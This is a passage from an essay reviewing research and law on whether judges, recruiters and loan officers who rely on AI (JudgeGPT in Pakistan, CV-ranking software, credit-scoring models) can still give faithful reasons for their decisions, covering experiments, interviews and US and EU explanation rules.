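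The last row shows the improvement in quality among 259 judges across the three groups. A more robust statistical test did not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect. The ratings also came from a language model, which may favour prose that resembles its own. To check them, the researchers had two Pakistani lawyers compare 90 pairs of rulings without knowing which came first. Leaving out ties, the lawyers agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time, so the model matched a lawyer's opinion about as often as the other lawyer did. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so neither figure is very high.

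More than half of the judges in the comparison group, who did not have JudgeGPT, said they used GPT or similar systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and the detector classified some of their text as AI-written. The results therefore compare judges who had a specialised tool and training with judges who often used other AI tools. The judges also submitted the rulings themselves and may have chosen better ones than they usually write.

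Even so, nothing here suggests that JudgeGPT made written reasons worse. The most concerning estimate in the table is the negative one for legal references, since citing law is part of giving legal grounds, but it is far too imprecise to show a decline. All of these results concern reasons that judges wrote with AI help.

### What judges asked for

The chat logs give some indication of whether judges or JudgeGPT did the reasoning. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort judges' requests by apparent purpose. Nearly 60% were for information about law or procedure, such as the time limit for an application. About a fifth were for tasks the judge had already specified, such as correcting a draft's grammar. In another fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to decide a case, produce the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over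 their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

Hendrickx's sparring partner was rare. On average, only about 4% of a judge's conversations asked for feedback on her own draft or reasoning.

Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where it was more likely to invent an answer. It also seemed to make judges more likely to reach a decision themselves and have JudgeGPT carry it out. The researchers take this as a sign that trained judges kept control of their work. However, trained judges also used JudgeGPT far more, sending 212 messages per judge. If about a fifth of those delegated something substantial, that is around 40 per judge, more than judges with only the general course sent in total. Training could therefore have reduced the share of messages that delegated work while increasing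 their number.

The categories also separate decisions from reasons less clearly than they separate decisions from tasks. The researchers told the model to classify a request as judge-specified when the judge had done all the intellectual work, but one of their examples was "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." That request gives a decision but no grounds, so JudgeGPT has to find them unless they appear elsewhere in the conversation. The fifth of requests counted as delegation may therefore leave out some in which the judge made the decision but left the reasoning to the AI, a use that training seems to have encouraged.

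The logs can also overstate how much judges delegate. A judge who has already worked out her ruling may paste in the facts and ask who should win, to see whether the AI agrees. The researchers classified only what judges typed, so that request would look like delegation. To tell checking from delegation, they would need to know what she thought before she opened the chat.

### What a better ruling shows

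A well-reasoned ruling used to be fairly good evidence that someone had worked through the case. In a Pakistani trial court with hardly any support staff, that person was probably the judge. Now that judges can use JudgeGPT, a clear ruling that cites the right statute no longer shows that the judge could defend it. Mehmood and colleagues did not ask judges to explain their rulings without the text in front of them, or take JudgeGPT away to see how they wrote without it. The experiment therefore does not show whether judges' ability to give reasons unaided improved, declined or stayed the same.

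Using JudgeGPT could have improved judges' ability to give reasons for their rulings. Most of the recorded requests were for information, and a judge who asks forty questions about procedure and reads the answers may learn some law. JudgeGPT also gave judges in understaffed courts research help similar to what judges elsewhere get from clerks.

Judges' reasoning could also have declined. Judges with JudgeGPT reported spending about as many hours a week on legal research as those without it, while districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. If both results hold for the same judges, they spent less time on each case. Little is lost if they saved that time on typing and correcting grammar. But writing out reasons also helps a judge test her decision. A judge who means to rule for the landlord may find, as she writes, that she can't explain away the photograph that supports the tenant,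 and change her mind. If she tells an AI that the landlord wins, it can write around the photograph or leave it out, and she may never notice the problem with her decision.

Courts have few occasions to find out whether a judge can explain a ruling that AI helped draft. A senior doctor can ask a junior one why she ruled out pneumonia, but an appeal court works from the written ruling and does not normally question the judge who signed it. Training courses would be a more natural place to test this. An instructor could choose a judge's recent ruling in a tenancy dispute and, without letting her reread it, ask whether she would have decided the same way if the tenant had taken a key photograph a month after moving in.

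For now, a false citation is the clearest sign that a judge has signed reasons without examining them. Wu reports that in 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued court documents with AI-generated errors, including nonexistent cases, false quotations and a false account of what a plaintiff had alleged. The judges attributed the errors to an intern and a clerk who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges corrected the documents.

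Neals then banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers. By contrast, Pakistan's Supreme Court in 2024 told judges using JudgeGPT to verify its references and preserve human oversight. Checking references should catch invented cases, but it will not show whether a judge adopted a real, relevant case chosen by the AI without thinking about why it applied.

Invented cases are also likely to become rarer. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* notes that JudgeGPT ran on a model older than today's reasoning models, which write better and hallucinate less. Rulings drafted with newer models should contain fewer falsehoods, so lawyers will be less likely to notice when a judge has not examined the reasons she signed.

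## Recruiters' reasons for choosing among AI-ranked candidates

A recruiter with several hundred applications may never open most of them, because software has sorted them before she starts reading. She can say why she preferred one person on her list to another, but she has no reasons of her own for leaving out the applicants who aren't on it. A judge who signs an AI-drafted ruling, by contrast, can still open the case file and look for what the draft left out.

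### Where the field narrows

Hiring usually begins when someone defines the job and its requirements. Recruiters then advertise the job or approach likely candidates (sourcing), compare applications with the requirements (screening), draw up a shortlist, hold interviews and make an offer. AI can reduce the number of candidates a recruiter considers at several stages. In sourcing, it may suggest people from a database, and in screening, it may reject applications outright or rank them so that the recruiter reads from the top and stops when she has enough for a shortlist.

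Suppose 300 people apply to manage a warehouse. Software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 20 applications and interviews five people. She can explain why she chose those five over the other 15. But she doesn't read the application of a man who ran the supply stores of a large hospital, which is much the same work. His CV never uses the word "warehouse", and the software ranked him 143rd.

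If a rejected applicant asks why he was turned down, the honest answer is that he ranked too low for anyone to read his application. The recruiter could open his file now and find a reason, such as the lack of a forklift licence, but this would justify the decision after the fact, and some of the people she interviewed may not have a licence either.

A recruiter without AI might not read all 300 applications. She might discard everyone without a degree, or stop once she has found ten good candidates. These rules are crude, but she knows them and can tell an applicant what they are.

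Companies commonly used software to filter or rank applicants before generative AI. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the US, the UK and Germany. More than 90% of those whose companies had a recruitment management system used it to filter or rank applicants. In the same survey, 88% agreed that qualified people are filtered out because their CVs don't exactly match the job description.

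### How recruiters describe their own control

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025. All had used generative AI in hiring, and most felt that they made the decisions themselves. One called herself "the deciding factor". But another, whose AI agent screened applications, said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the agent did only what she told it. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the candidates her filter removed.

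A recruiter who wrote the bot's instructions can give a reason of sorts for each rejection, because she knows what criteria she set. But that reason holds only if the bot applied her criteria correctly, which she can't confirm if she never looks at the candidates it rejected.

AI also influenced the reasons for choosing among the remaining candidates. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews for hiring managers. One recruiter said people very rarely went back to the interview transcript.

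A recruitment director said his team had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. One item well down the list did not belong there, and it distorted the ranking of candidates. A team member could truthfully have said that a candidate lost marks on that item. That reason would also have been faithful, since the marks did affect the ranking, but nobody had decided that the item mattered.

Many of the recruiters had also stopped trusting CVs, because applicants use AI to tailor them to the job description. They relied instead on gut instinct, "vibe checks" and whether someone would fit the company's culture, which several saw as the part of their work that AI couldn't do. These judgments may well be the recruiters' own, but an applicant rejected as "not the right fit" has nothing specific to dispute, and Surati and colleagues warn that judging people on fit can let bias in. In trying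 to keep a role for their own judgment, recruiters may be coming to rely on the reasons they find hardest to explain.

Some recruiters had learned from AI. One asked it to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates. She thought she would know far more after proper training, and compared using AI-written screening questions to "reading from a prompter".

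These accounts come from 22 recruiters who volunteered. The researchers first contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and reached a few others in different ways. They did not observe the recruiters at work or test how well the recruiters could explain a particular choice.

### Knowledge that only the recruiter has

A recruiter who has met a candidate has information the software lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading an AI's reasoning. Their 752 online participants acted as hiring managers, and about 60% had some hiring experience.

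Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The fit score represented what a manager learns by meeting someone. A formula generated the correct hiring decisions, with weights of 1.5 for fit, 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Participants did not see the formula and had to work out the pattern from ten past decisions. The AI had the same ten decisions but not the fit scores.

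For example, two candidates might have equal education. One scores 4 for experience and 2 for fit, which adds 7.8 under the formula (4 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.5). The other scores 3 for experience and 4 for fit, which adds 9.6. An AI that has only the experience scores would rank the first candidate higher, but a manager who also knows the fit scores has good reason to prefer the second.

Participants judged 20 candidates without the fit scores and then 20 with them. Before the second set, the researchers told participants that the AI did not have the scores. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning for it.

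| AI reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, without fit scores | Agreed with AI, with fit scores | Gain in accuracy from fit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

With the fit scores, all three groups became more accurate and followed the AI less. But the groups that read the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance on it less, and their accuracy improved by two or three points less. That difference is small, and part of it may be because these groups had less room to improve. Seeing the reasoning had already made them modestly more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was a good policy.

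Chen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the AI's reasoning before participants read it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the writer were still working out the answer. The result was close to an after-the-fact justification, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasive summaries of AI reasoning than about the raw reasoning.

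The researchers recorded recruiters' decisions but not their reasons, though the result matters for both. Suppose a candidate clearly explains to a recruiter how he halved stock losses at his last warehouse. If she disregards this because of the AI's neat argument about years of experience, her written reasons will leave out the one point that the software could not have supplied.

### Wrong advice and biased advice

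Explanations also did little to protect people from wrong advice in five online experiments in Germany with 1,403 students and human resources (HR) employees. Participants checked 16 CVs against a list of criteria for a senior job at a car company. Half the applicants were suitable, and the advice was right about three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, people did worse than those given none. HR employees followed wrong advice about as often as students did, and it made little difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or an AI.

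Three of the experiments added explanations. Two used heat maps to highlight the words in a CV that had influenced the AI, and one of these two had no time limit. The third showed a bar for each criterion, coloured green if the applicant met it in full. If every bar was green and the AI still called the applicant unsuitable, the mistake should have been easy to spot. Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. This counts against the idea that people will catch errors if checking is easy enough, although the participants' choices had no real consequences. Only students saw the explanations, so the experiments don't show how HR employees would have used them.

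Because the criteria were strict, the researchers could easily have scored reasons too, by asking anyone who wrongly rejected an applicant which criterion the applicant had failed. They measured only decisions, confidence and ratings of the advice, but they suggest that future studies ask for a short justification.

A bias in the AI's advice can be harder to detect than a wrong answer about one person. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with a simulated AI. The jobs came from 16 varied occupations, as the researchers explain in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*. Some versions of the AI favoured White candidates and others non-White candidates.

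According to HR Dive, people who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With a moderately biased AI, their choices leaned the same way as its recommendations. With a severely biased AI, their choices were only slightly less biased than its advice. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that people selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Surati and colleagues point out that none of the participants were HR professionals.

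Participants in that experiment could probably have given a respectable reason for each choice, such as a relevant degree or a longer work history. If the researchers had collected those reasons, they could have applied the earlier test of faithfulness by checking whether the qualifications participants cited changed with the direction of the AI's bias.

### Seeing the ranking before or after the applicants

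The order in which a recruiter works may affect whether she has her own reasons by the time she sees a ranking. In a laboratory experiment in Germany, 122 people, most of them students, chose one of six applicants in each of five rounds. They listened to recordings, about a minute long, of the applicants introducing themselves. One group saw a software ranking before choosing, another chose before seeing the ranking and could then change their minds, and a third had no ranking.

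People who saw the ranking after choosing were more satisfied with their decisions. Their belief in their own ability to select staff (self-efficacy) also rose more. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took or how responsible they felt. By the last rounds, nearly everyone chose one of the best applicants.

People may have felt more capable because they had worked through the applicants themselves, or they may have enjoyed being right, since the ranking was reliable and matched their first choice 84% of the time. The researchers did not test whether these participants could explain their choices any better than the others, so the result only indirectly supports deciding before seeing advice.

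In *Check the box!* (2023), 93 participants, again mostly students, used an AI dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard contained deliberate errors, such as underrating an applicant because it did not recognise an academic title. The researchers told one group that it was legally responsible for checking the dashboard's assessments and would later have to answer questions about its reasoning.

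These people reported feeling more responsible, but they did not examine the applicants' details significantly more than a control group did. People who were instead warned about system errors checked the details more on some measures, but they chose no better. The task was easy, and there was little room for improvement because participants in every group picked more than four of the five right applicants on average.

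The researchers never asked the promised questions about reasoning. None of these hiring studies scored written reasons from working recruiters or from people playing recruiters. Their results cover decisions, feelings about decisions, or recruiters' general accounts of their work.

### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed records of 27 months of recruiters' work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. For each job, AI software offers them a list of 100 candidates, which they are free to ignore. They checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695, or 37%.

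These recruiters decided job by job whether to defer to the AI, rather than doing so by habit. Their choice often depended on how difficult the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in. The list also did not exclude anyone, because recruiters could still search the whole database after reading it.

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Contacting only the AI's top-ranked candidates would have given a ratio of 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 for those who checked it. It was highest, at 0.88, for candidates whom recruiters found in their own searches after reading the list.

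The recruiters decided when to use the list, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs involved. The records also don't show why reading an unbalanced list would lead to more balanced searches, especially as Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender in its search results. The recruiters may have noticed that the list lacked certain kinds of candidates and looked for them. A one-line note with each search could have settled this. For example, a recruiter might have written, "Everyone suggested comes from a large firm, so I looked for people from small ones," which is a reason that takes account of the people the AI left out.

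### What employers have to explain

The man the software ranked 143rd may have no right to know why he was rejected. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of certain hiring tools and a notice to candidates. Wang and colleagues point out that the notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. An audit can show that a tool favours one group over another, but he couldn't learn from it why his application failed.

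Surati and colleagues note that several new state laws require action against such disparities, citing 2024 laws in Colorado and Illinois. Illinois also requires employers to tell applicants that they use AI in hiring, but this notice doesn't explain the result. Colorado's law, as passed, went further by requiring employers to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision and say how AI had contributed to them. Lawmakers postponed its effective date in 2025.

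In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. The AI Act classes specified recruitment systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. As adopted in 2024, it also lets people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Start dates are shifting in both Colorado and the EU, so employers need to check which of these duties currently apply to them.

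Surati and colleagues argue that laws aimed at automated decisions can miss much of AI's influence, because a recruiter can say that a person made the final choice. That is true of the five people she interviewed. The claim is much weaker for the 280 applicants whose applications nobody read, who have a good argument that their rejections were solely automated. If one of them obtained a human review, the recruiter would be forming reasons about that applicant for the first time. To explain the original rejection, the employer would need to know which criteria the software applied and how the applicant scored on them.

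Applicants care about explanations. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Offering a meaningful explanation raised the chance that they would choose a system by about 13 percentage points, and having a human make the decision raised it by about 27. But they preferred a system in which AI advises a human over one in which AI screens applicants first by only 3 points. Job seekers who want a human decision may not realise that AI screening, unlike AI advice, can reject them before a human sees their application.

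## Lenders' explanations of refusals that a model recommended

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing someone a loan, whereas US employers can usually reject job applicants without saying why. Lenders can generate their reasons by formula and send them in thousands of near-identical letters, known as adverse action notices. The letters may be accurate even if nobody at the lender could have written one without software.

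### What a US refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets the rules for complying with it. A lender normally has 30 days to decide on a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), writes these rules. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, though it doesn't set a fixed number.

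The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. In effect, the law requires faithful reasons, whereas a judge's duty to explain a ruling does not clearly require them. A lender has to name a factor that counted heavily even if its connection to repayment is obscure, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile". But the lender need not say how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so a faithful letter can explain very little. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

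Separate rules apply when software and staff share the decision. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the lender's stated reasons must come from the score. If she passed it and an employee then refused her, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If she scored in a grey band between approval and refusal and an employee turned her down, they must come from both. These rules assume that the lender can separate the employee's reasons from the model's, which may be impossible if the employee reads the score before opening the file.

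### Choosing the main reason on a scorecard

Suppose a lender awards points for four factors and approves anyone who scores at least 150. An applicant gets 20 of 80 points for credit use (the share of her available credit that she has borrowed), 15 of 60 for the length of her credit history, 50 of 70 for income and 30 of 40 for recent enquiries from other lenders. Her total is 115, so the lender refuses her.

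The main reason for the refusal depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. She scored 60 points below the maximum on credit use and 45 below it on history, so by that measure credit use is the main reason. But suppose approved applicants average 45 points for credit use, 50 for history, 55 for income and 32 for enquiries. She is 25 points below their average on credit use and 35 below it on history, so history becomes the main reason.

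The CFPB's commentary describes two other comparisons, one with applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff and one with all applicants. It accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of one of these. The approved applicants in this example average 182 points in total, well above the cutoff. The last two rows of the table use invented averages for the commentary's two groups.

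| Compared with | Credit use | Length of history | Income | Enquiries | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points | 80 − 20 = 60 | 60 − 15 = 45 | 70 − 50 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 | Credit use |
| All approved applicants | 45 − 20 = 25 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 55 − 50 = 5 | 32 − 30 = 2 | History |
| Applicants just above the cutoff | 43 − 20 = 23 | 33 − 15 = 18 | 47 − 50 = −3 | 29 − 30 = −1 | Credit use |
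| All applicants | 38 − 20 = 18 | 42 − 15 = 27 | 48 − 50 = −2 | 29 − 30 = −1 | History |

So even the two official methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, and the lender may use either. The difference matters to the applicant because she could pay down a credit card in a few months but can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. A letter that gave two reasons would name both factors under either method. But if the model uses 30 factors and the letter has room for only four, the choice of method can determine which ones she learns about.

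A computer can do all of this arithmetic, and an employee who reads "length of credit history" from the screen is telling the applicant the truth. If the applicant asks why the bank listed that instead of her card balance, the employee would need to know which group the bank compared her with, and why it chose that group, to answer. Someone who built the system may once have had a good answer, but the bank can keep sending accurate letters for years after that person leaves.

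Anyone with the table can check a scorecard, because its points add up. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that newer credit models may rely on hundreds of interacting variables. Before it can compare the applicant with anyone, a lender using such a model needs separate software to estimate how much each variable contributed.

### US rules since 2025

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that using a complex algorithm did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons for a refusal. A second circular, in 2023, warned them not to pick reasons from the regulation's sample forms if those weren't the real reasons. The bureau withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025)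 lists the second in the same batch.

The bureau withdrew its advice about AI, but the commentary still requires any lender that uses a scoring system to give accurate reasons. It makes no exception for models that the lender can't interpret.

In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three main changes, none of which concerns refusal letters. One still affects what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives, because it effectively ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on 21 July, although lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), think it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's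 reading of the Act. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

A letter could correctly give "rental history" as a reason even if that factor excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Under the new rule, the applicant would have an accurate reason and fewer grounds for disputing it. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework leaves out fair-lending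 risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

By contrast, Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require banks to tell customers when they use AI, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state has also adopted rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

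### The right to an explanation in the EU

EU law is less specific about the number and wording of reasons and focuses more on how the automated assessment worked. Bauer and colleagues describe the leading case, in which a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of a poor credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but the scoring firm cited trade secrets and would not explain the first one.

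In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to relevant information, in a form she could understand, about how the firm had used her data to reach that result, and that trade secrecy did not automatically override this right. Bauer and colleagues think the court meant an explanation of why she received her particular score, which would show her what she could change to get a different one.

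The refused applicant on the scorecard needed 35 more points. She could have gained them from credit use alone or credit history alone, but not from income and enquiries, which together could have added only 30. Explaining a refusal by the changes that would have reversed it doesn't depend on a choice of average. The lender still has to choose which change to mention, and telling an applicant to have a longer credit history is of little use as advice.

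The revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 2026, adds rights for loan applicants whom a lender assesses automatically. They will be able to give their views, request a review and ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. The AI Act also gives applicants a right to an explanation of the AI's role, but this has the same uncertain timetable as the Act's hiring rules.

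A bank can meet the US requirement with four short phrases chosen by software. The directive calls for a person to be involved, so the bank needs an employee who understands the assessment well enough to discuss it.

### The employee who speaks to the customer

German research suggests that such an employee can be hard to find. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes how banks commonly sort applications with a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow cases go to risk analysts, who examine the finances and decide for themselves.

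The customer first deals with a front-desk employee, who can see the credit score but has no authority over the decision when the signal is clear. In an ordinary case with a red signal, he has to explain a refusal that he did not make and cannot change. He can sometimes get a case reopened, however. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave for whom he would never have thought a mortgage possible, until a colleague told him to have the application processed manually.

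Most of these systems follow fixed if-then rules rather than using adaptive AI. Some of the employees interviewed did not know which kind their bank used, and the researchers found that nobody had a complete view of the process. The researchers relied on interviews and did not test how well staff could explain a particular refusal.

In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) report what loan consultants at a large German bank told customers. The bank handed its loan decisions to a predictive AI system in 2017. Consultants entered the customer's data and had to present the result to the customer, but could not overrule it. Between 2019 and 2025, one of the researchers spent about 31 days observing at the bank and spoke with 55 consultants and 15 customers.

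For each refusal, the system produced a page of bullet points to help the consultant explain it. The consultants often could not understand them. One consultant described a customer with an above-average income and no debts, whom the system had refused because of an "unstable financial situation", and wondered what that was supposed to mean.

The consultants responded by keeping the screen turned away from the customer and giving reasons from their own experience, such as a bad credit history or a new income threshold. One found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency markets for a new threshold, and asked, "How should the customer know?" The researchers call this masking. They think the consultants feared that customers would stop needing them if they saw how little the consultants now decided.

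Customers noticed that the reasons did not fit their circumstances. When a consultant told one man that his credit history was the problem, he said he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. The man found this weird but did not argue further. Others deferred to the consultant as the expert or decided to try another bank.

This is unusually direct evidence about stated reasons, because the consultants gave theirs with the AI's explanation in front of them, and some were plainly unfaithful. Unlike the participants in the experiments on moral advice, who seemed unaware of what had influenced them, these consultants knew that their reasons had not produced the decision. They could still explain a loan refusal in banking terms, and were doing so. But they had no faithful reasons of their own to give, because they had not made the decision,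 and the AI's explanation only approximated how the model had reached its answer.

A bank that put an invented income threshold in a US refusal letter would break the rule that stated reasons must be accurate, but an employee's spoken explanation is much harder to check.

The same researchers also studied a biotechnology company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm, where employees also had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) concludes that employees rarely pass AI outputs on unchanged, though the changes differed. Employees who sorted seeds for the biotechnology company at first gave their colleagues vague answers about seed colour, much as the loan consultants did with customers. The colleagues kept asking, and over time the sorters began to use the AI's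 outputs in their explanations. The recruiters showed the AI's scores and graphs prominently to senior managers, who doubted that recruiters had any special expertise.

Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to feedback. The seed sorters dealt with the same people continually, while a loan customer might apply once in several years and then leave without complaining. This explanation seems plausible, but comparing three organisations that differ in many other ways cannot test it. If it is right, a bank that wants better explanations needs customers, or someone acting for them, who will ask follow-up questions.

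### Whether explanations help customers find mistakes

An honest account of how the system worked might have helped the bank's customers, but an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, suggests that this depends on what the account contains and what has gone wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five loan applicants in turn. Participants saw each applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers and knew that the algorithm could be wrong.

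One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, its sources and the averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm had used the data. A second group saw only the factors that affected the algorithm's decision, with the importance and direction of each. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the percentage of people in the first group who judged each case correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the figure was for each of the other groups.

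| Case | All data | Factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Nearly everyone caught the data error, a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's details. Faults in the algorithm's logic were harder to spot, and more information about that logic made people worse at spotting them. In one case, the algorithm refused someone because of past debt collection accounts, although he earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of his credit. People who could read the rule may have checked that the algorithm had followed it without asking whether the rule was sensible. The group that saw only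 the data accepted the correct decisions about as often as the others did, so it was not simply more suspicious in general.

People who learned more about the logic were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The share who felt confident was 72% in the first group and four to six points higher in the others.

The last two rows need some caution. Those refusals counted as wrong because the researchers' simplified model of repayment had made a wrong prediction, which participants had no way to check. A reasonable person could think that past debt collections justify a refusal. Belton and colleagues also gave every group some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of these is better than none. It measured whether people could spot errors, and participants picked their reasons from a list, so it shows little about how well they could have argued their case.

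Still, the result matters for how legislators design these duties. A US refusal letter names factors, as the second explanation does, but in much less detail. Colorado's requirement to show customers the data is closer to the first, though customers there might not see how other applicants compare. On this evidence, the data could be more useful to someone whose details are right but whom the model has judged badly. Neither would help the man with no debts if the consultant had made up the reason, since he would check a credit file that had nothing to do with the refusal.

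### What loan officers know that the model doesn't

Some lenders let staff depart from the model's recommendation, which gives staff a chance to form their own reasons. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested how useful this freedom is. They worked with a platform that scored the customers of 428 companies that sell goods on credit. For each customer, a machine-learning model recommended how much credit to allow. The researchers randomly gave half the companies a slider to raise or lower the recommendation, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

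Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their credit risk improved more than that of the others. But the improvement came entirely from customers that were private firms with neither public accounts nor social media pages. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more future orders. They may have been pursuing sales as well as repayment, and the model did not factor in sales.

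A slider records how much someone disagrees with a model but not why. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also had access to written comments in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, their study of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and files a report.

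The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. Officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans but reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the money lent, so their losses from departing from the AI's advice must have exceeded their gains. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. That share is less surprising given that the company had brought officers in partly because the AI was turning too many people away.

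Officers added more value when their comments were longer or mentioned soft information, meaning details that would have been hard for the AI to measure. Examples include the borrower's suppliers and customers, support from family, the story behind a lawsuit, or a recommendation from an existing client. These details made the most difference when the officer was overriding the AI.

Few studies compare written reasons with how the decisions turned out, so this result is useful, though each measure of soft information was associated with a change of only about 3% to 13% of a standard deviation in the profit difference. Officers did worse at busy times, shortly before dinner, and when they were unfamiliar with the borrower's industry, and such limits explained more of the variation than soft information did. Careful officers might also write longer comments and make better decisions without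 one causing the other, and an officer who already liked an applicant might write more in the applicant's favour. However, comments that were only after-the-fact justifications would be unlikely to predict profit.

The study covers only approved loans, so it doesn't show whether officers had equally good reasons for their refusals. The officers also had the AI's help in giving the reasons in their comments, because they had read its report before they met the applicant.

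The company's loan officers made all the decisions until 2020, and the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers instead of bringing back the old ones, so comparing the periods before and after the AI worked alone cannot show whether the original officers could still assess a borrower unaided after more than two years without practice.

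## Whether the ability remains when the AI is taken away

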